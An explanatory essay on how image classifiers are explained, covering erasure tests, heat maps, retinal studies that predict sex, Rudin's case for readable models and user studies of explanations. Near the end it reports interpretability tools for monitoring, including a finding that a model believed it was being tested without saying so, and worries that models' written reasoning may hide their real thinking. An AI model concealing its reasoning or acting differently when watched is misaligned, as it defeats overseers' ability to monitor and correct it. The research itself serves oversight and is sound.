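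Language models may also write in a notation that people have to decipher. During one game, GPT-6 Astra kept notes such as "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1", which ARC Prize interprets as the level, the rotation of one mechanism and the length of another. The model wrote these notes for its own use, and they worked. It scored much higher still when it could keep its hidden reasoning, which nobody outside OpenAI can read.

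Readable code can still be inspected in ways that network weights cannot. Someone who suspects that the bird classifier relies on the background can search its functions for words such as "vegetation", delete the matching functions and retrain the forest. That search would have found two of the three features that mattered most for the misclassified bird, but it would have missed the most important one, "colourfulness in the centre", because its description doesn't indicate that it might be measuring water.

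## What this means for explaining classifiers

Someone who wants to know why a classifier labeled a picture a crow might receive the code that made the decision, a photograph of a similar crow, or a sentence that another model wrote afterwards. People call all of these explanations, but they go wrong in different ways.

The classifier runs code such as LeaPR's directly, so the code is an accurate account of how the decision was made. The names in a rule can still mislead, as they do when there is leakage. To check a name such as "black wings", you have to change only the wings in the picture and see whether the score changes, as it should. The score should stay the same when only the beak changes.

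A precedent, such as a stored patch in a prototype network, also contributes to the classifier's decision. Removing the patch and running the classifier again shows how much it contributed. But if the patch and the new picture both show a bird's head, most readers will also assume that the visible likeness between the heads mattered. Checking that requires a separate test that changes one property of the picture at a time.

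A description made afterwards, such as a heat map, a sentence or a simpler model that imitates the classifier, plays no part in the classifier's decision. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such a description must be wrong for some inputs, because one that was right about every input could replace the classifier.

A description that nearly always predicts the classifier's answer may still give the wrong reason for it. Rudin gives the example of software that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Suppose the software uses only age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions. Its explanation would be that the software predicts arrest because a person is black, which is wrong because the software was never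 given anyone's race.

Heat maps have a different weakness. They show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. Rudin reproduces two maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same, so neither explains why the network would choose one label over the other.

### Erasing the named feature

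The obvious way to test a description is to erase the feature it names and see whether the decision changes, but this test can miss features that the decision depends on. Suppose a classifier outputs "ship" whenever it detects at least two of hull, mast and harbour, and the picture contains all three. Erasing any one of them leaves the output unchanged, so "because of the hull" would look wrong, even though the decision depends only on these three features.

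*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) deals with this by erasing concepts in groups. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that keeps the decision the same when the others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the decision. In the invented example, any two of the three concepts form a set of either kind. In the paper's examples of correctly classified pictures, "harbour" alone could be enough for a ship and "forest" for a deer, even though both concepts describe the background.

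The method only erases concepts from a vocabulary given to it beforehand, so it can't find a feature missing from that list. Erasing things from the picture itself also has side effects. A grey patch over a bird's wings produces a picture unlike anything in the training set, and the classifier may react to the patch.

An image generator can make more natural changes. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a method that alters eye scans to change their diagnosis. To turn a healthy scan into one with drusen, a type of deposit under the retina, the generator added bumps to one of the layers. To make a scan with diabetic swelling look healthy, it filled in the cavities. Some of the altered scans looked artificial, which helped people in a user study spot them.

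Doctors can judge these changes because they already know what the diseases look like. When nobody knows which sign to look for, a person can compare the two pictures and still not be able to say what changed.

### A difference that eye doctors had not noticed

People can understand a classifier that has to use their concepts, but it may miss something in the images. It may be more accurate if it finds its own features, but then it may rely on features that nobody has a word for.

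The best-known case concerns photographs of the retina, the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks at Google on photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks could tell a patient's sex from a photograph, which eye doctors couldn't. Their AUC was 0.97 on two separate groups of patients, meaning that, given a random man and a random woman, the network rates the man's photograph as more likely to be male 97% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

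Poplin and colleagues made heat maps to find out which parts of the eye mattered for each prediction. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from separate, smaller networks, while the score of 0.97 came from averaging ten larger ones, so even perfect heat maps would not have described the networks that achieved that score.

Other studies confirmed that retinal photographs contain information about a person's sex. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a model that clinicians trained without writing any code, which reached an AUC of 0.93. On photographs from another clinic, the model was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease in the fovea, the area of sharpest vision. The comparison is a natural erasure test, but a crude one, because eyes with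 a diseased fovea may differ in other ways too. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) also reports an AUC of 0.93 from one photograph, and 0.95 from averaging the predictions for both eyes.

#### From a network to a measurement

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out how male and female eyes differ in photographs. They trained their own network on 3,306 photographs, all of healthy eyes so that it couldn't use sex differences in disease. Then they looked at heat maps and at photographs that a program had altered to make the network's answer more strongly male or female. The "male" versions tended to gain thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc.

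The researchers treated these impressions only as a source of ideas. They wrote down 14 specific hypotheses, such as that men's blood vessels have more branches, and measured each property in 100 new photographs. Nine differed significantly between men and women. They then measured those nine in 400 further photographs, with a correction for testing several hypotheses at once, and five held up. The last two columns give the size of the difference in standard deviations:

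| | Men | Women | 100 photographs | 400 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the vessel network | 349 | 333 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Branches in the vessel network | 351 | 335 | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Brightness around the optic disc | 0.669 | 0.682 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Total length of the branches (pixels) | 11,381 | 11,148 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Area covered by vessels, upper outer quarter | 14.2% | 13.9% | 0.61 | 0.19 |

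All five differences shrank in the larger set. This is common when researchers pick the most striking results from a small sample, because some of those results are large partly by luck. The difference in vessel coverage over the whole photograph fell from 0.59 to 0.01 and is no longer on the list. The remaining differences are small. If the measurements follow bell curves, someone who always guessed that the eye with more nodes was the man's would be right about 58% of the time.

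Delavari and colleagues then taught the signs to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such images. In each trial, participants saw one male and one female eye and had to pick the male one. The training took about 15 minutes and included 50 practice pairs with feedback.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% |

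As with the chick sexers, experience hardly mattered once somebody had put the difference into words. An AUC is also a success rate on such pairs, so these scores are comparable to the network's, which had an AUC of 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. Delavari and colleagues consider this consistent with participants having learned everything the researchers had extracted from the network. But even equal scores wouldn't show that people and the network use the same features. No group practised without the descriptions, so participants may also have learned something from the practice pairs that the descriptions didn't include.

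The study shows that men's and women's retinas differ in these five ways. It's weaker evidence about the network, because none of its tests changed the vessels in a photograph and checked whether the network's answer changed. This may not matter to a scientist, since a wrong guess about a network can still lead to a true discovery about eyes, but it does matter to someone who wants to know why the network classified a particular patient as male.

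The five signs also leave most of the original puzzle unsolved, because 66% is far from 97%. An earlier team led by Yamashita started instead with about 40 measurements suggested by clinical knowledge and reached 77.9% accuracy by combining those that differed. Delavari and colleagues point out that this team didn't correct for testing so many measurements. If all 40 were useless, we would still expect two to pass a 5% significance test by chance.

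Eye doctors don't seem to have adopted the signs. *Evolution of Oculomics*, a review from January 2026, still describes age and sex as features human experts cannot discern in retinal scans. Clinics would have little reason to use the signs, since the patient's sex is normally already recorded. Delavari and colleagues chose sex because most medical datasets include it, and hoped that the same procedure would find signs of diseases such as Alzheimer's. They acknowledge that its clinical usefulness remains unproven.

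Some recent work on retinal images starts with properties that people can name. *Evidence-Guided Selection of Retinal Vessel Segmentation Pipelines* (2026) describes a classifier that uses 11 blood-vessel measurements, each of which a doctor can link to a particular ring around the optic disc. The classifier was right on 33 of 45 images, or 35 after steps to stabilise the measurements. The aim was to see how errors in tracing the vessels affect the result, not to maximise accuracy.

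*Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) reports that the performance of pretrained image networks changed when the researchers standardised how much of the retina each photograph showed and where the retina lay in the frame. An unnamed feature that such a network learns may therefore be a new medical sign, or it may only reflect how the photograph was taken.

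### Building classifiers that people can read

Rudin advises against explaining opaque classifiers in high-stakes decisions and recommends building readable ones instead. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms Rudin's team tried on a fixed set of data differed in performance by at most 1%. Readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

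COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict re-arrest, needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin reports that a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. Using more inputs also makes data-entry errors more likely. If people mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

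Rudin also argues that when the data allow many different models with about the same accuracy, at least one of them is likely to be readable. This is a reason to look for a readable model, though it doesn't guarantee finding one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposed policy that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. This would rule out nearly all opaque models for such decisions, because it's very hard to prove that no such readable model exists.

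The argument is strongest for data that already consist of meaningful features, such as age and past crimes. Images don't, as Rudin acknowledges, though Rudin thinks it possible to build some readability into image classifiers without losing accuracy, and was one of the designers of ProtoPNet. The surveys that Wan and colleagues reviewed generally agree that there is a trade-off between performance and transparency. The results from 2025 and 2026 already described give an idea of its size when converted into mistakes per 100 pictures:

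| | Ordinary network | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, six bottleneck models | 27 | 26 to 30 |
| Everyday objects, the same six | 11 | 17 to 48 |
| Skin lesions, about five concepts per decision | 21 | 27 |
| ImageNet, about five concepts per decision | 24 | 28 |
| Handwritten digits, features written as code | 1.2 | 3.1 |

Rudin seems to be right about birds, where people have a good list of attributes. But the readable model makes about six more mistakes per 100 pictures of skin lesions, which is hard to dismiss in a clinic. The true gap may be larger, because some of the readable models' accuracy comes from leakage. But a doctor who can see the concepts might catch some of the extra mistakes.

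Mengaldo (2024) argues in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* that explaining opaque models is a way to find new knowledge. This conflicts with Rudin less than the titles suggest, since Rudin accepts opaque models as a tool for discovery but objects to letting them make the final decision. The retina study roughly follows that division. People used the network to choose where to look, then checked measurements that anyone can repeat.

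But it is also a problem for discovery that many models can be equally accurate. If two networks classify eyes equally well, one might rely on the vessels and the other on the fovea, so explaining only one of them would miss some of the features that distinguish the eyes. The retinal studies differ in this way. One pointed to the optic disc for men and the macula, the region around the fovea, for women, while Delavari and colleagues never tested the macula's other properties because nothing about them stood out in their visualisations.

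### Whether explanations help people

An explanation can pass every technical test and still be useless to the person who reads it. One way to check whether it helps is to have people predict what the classifier will do. In the user study in *VisionLogic* (2025), participants first see pictures with explanations and the classifier's answers. They then see new pictures without either and are told to predict the classifier's answer, even if they think it's wrong. A control group sees no explanations, which is essential because people can often guess the answer from the picture alone.

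*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which participants studied five examples at a time and then predicted the classifier's answers to seven new pictures. Their predictions were worse with uninformative explanations than with none.

It's less clear how much people gain when a reasonable explanation becomes more accurate. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) discusses earlier research on several image tasks, which found no clear link between how correct explanations were and how well people predicted the model's behavior. On some image datasets, more correct explanations even went with poorer understanding, perhaps because they were more complicated. Images are a difficult test because people can make up for a poor explanation by looking at the image themselves.

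Explanations also make people trust predictions more than they should. *HIVE* (2021) tested two methods that highlight parts of the image and two that use prototypes, including ProtoPNet, with 50 participants in each study. Participants generally believed a prediction that came with an explanation, even when the prediction was wrong.

Readable concepts may not expose shortcuts by themselves. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants did not seem to care whether a concept-based explanation suggested that the AI had used the background. LeaPR's descriptions mentioned vegetation, but that helps only a reader who realises that a bird classifier shouldn't rely on plants.

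#### Correcting the model

People do better when they can edit a model's concepts than when they can only read them. In an exploratory analysis, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* looked at cases in which the model's final answer was right but some of its concepts were wrong. When participants could only read the concepts, each wrong one multiplied their odds of giving the right answer by 0.72. For example, if 80% would have been right with no wrong concepts, about 74% would be right with one and 67% with two. When participants could edit the concepts, the errors had almost no effect. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), and no case had more than two wrong concepts.

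People are sensible to reject a good answer when the model's reason for it is bad, but at least in that case, they end up worse off than if they had seen only the answer.

Koh and colleagues only simulated corrections to a model's concepts. Furby et al. (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, point out that earlier work had not shown whether people's corrections improve the joint performance of person and model. They tested this in studies with experts and lay people, using both an accurate and an inaccurate model for the lay participants.

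The evidence is better for permanently removing a bad concept from a model. Furby et al. describe an earlier experiment in which people chose concepts to delete from a biased classifier. Deleting those concepts worked better than deleting random ones, and almost as well as retraining the model on suitable data.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) had people mark suspicious concepts in two kinds of model. They saw the ten best-matching image patches for each concept in the prototype network PIP-Net, and phrases for the other model. In the instructions, the researchers warned participants about shortcuts and gave the example of a wolf classifier that relies on snow. They had also added some likely shortcuts to the list of phrases. This probably made the task easier than in practice, where nobody tells users that there is a shortcut to find.

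### Describing a trained network

Many classifiers in use are networks that nobody designed to be readable, so people will keep trying to describe them after they are built. For years, the most ambitious plan was to break a network into understandable components and work out how they produce its behaviour. The resulting description would be close to the rule the network uses.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from this plan. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, and that the team now favours work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating a network's internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already uses tools for this in monitoring, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Google DeepMind's team made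 a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

One method for translating activity into text is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two copies of the language model under study. One copy turns a list of activations $\mathbf{a}$ into a description, and the other has to rebuild the activations from the description alone:

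$$\mathbf{a} \;\longrightarrow\; \text{description} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{\mathbf{a}}$$

Training rewards the pair when $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ is close to $\mathbf{a}$. The result is already in English, so it doesn't need to be named, unlike the entries of a sparse autoencoder.

The English descriptions could be false even if the rebuilding is accurate. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which "blue" stands for something else, much as random phrases can carry all of CLIP's information about a picture. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, but they found that the descriptions became more informative during training. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers checked these findings with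 other methods. These results come from language models, so they don't show how well the method would describe an image classifier's features.

The reasons a vision-language model gives may not be the real ones either, and Lindsey worries that what models write will become a poorer guide to how they think. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

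Some researchers still try to read the network directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field misread its early evidence. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in InceptionV1, an older image network, were easy to interpret, and researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata blames flaws in that network's design and weak tools for studying it. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons became easy to interpret.

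If this is right, sparse autoencoders may be unnecessary, at least for image networks, and researchers could name the network's own units instead of the entries in an autoencoder's dictionary, which may differ from one training run to the next. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests written descriptions of neurons in language models, for example by using a description to predict how a neuron will respond or to write new inputs that should activate it.

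These tests are stricter than looking at the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly, but they still only measure what the neuron responds to. A classifier may hardly use a neuron, even one with an excellent description. To learn whether a neuron called "harbour" is why the classifier answers "ship", someone has to switch it off, alone and together with other neurons, and see whether the answer changes.
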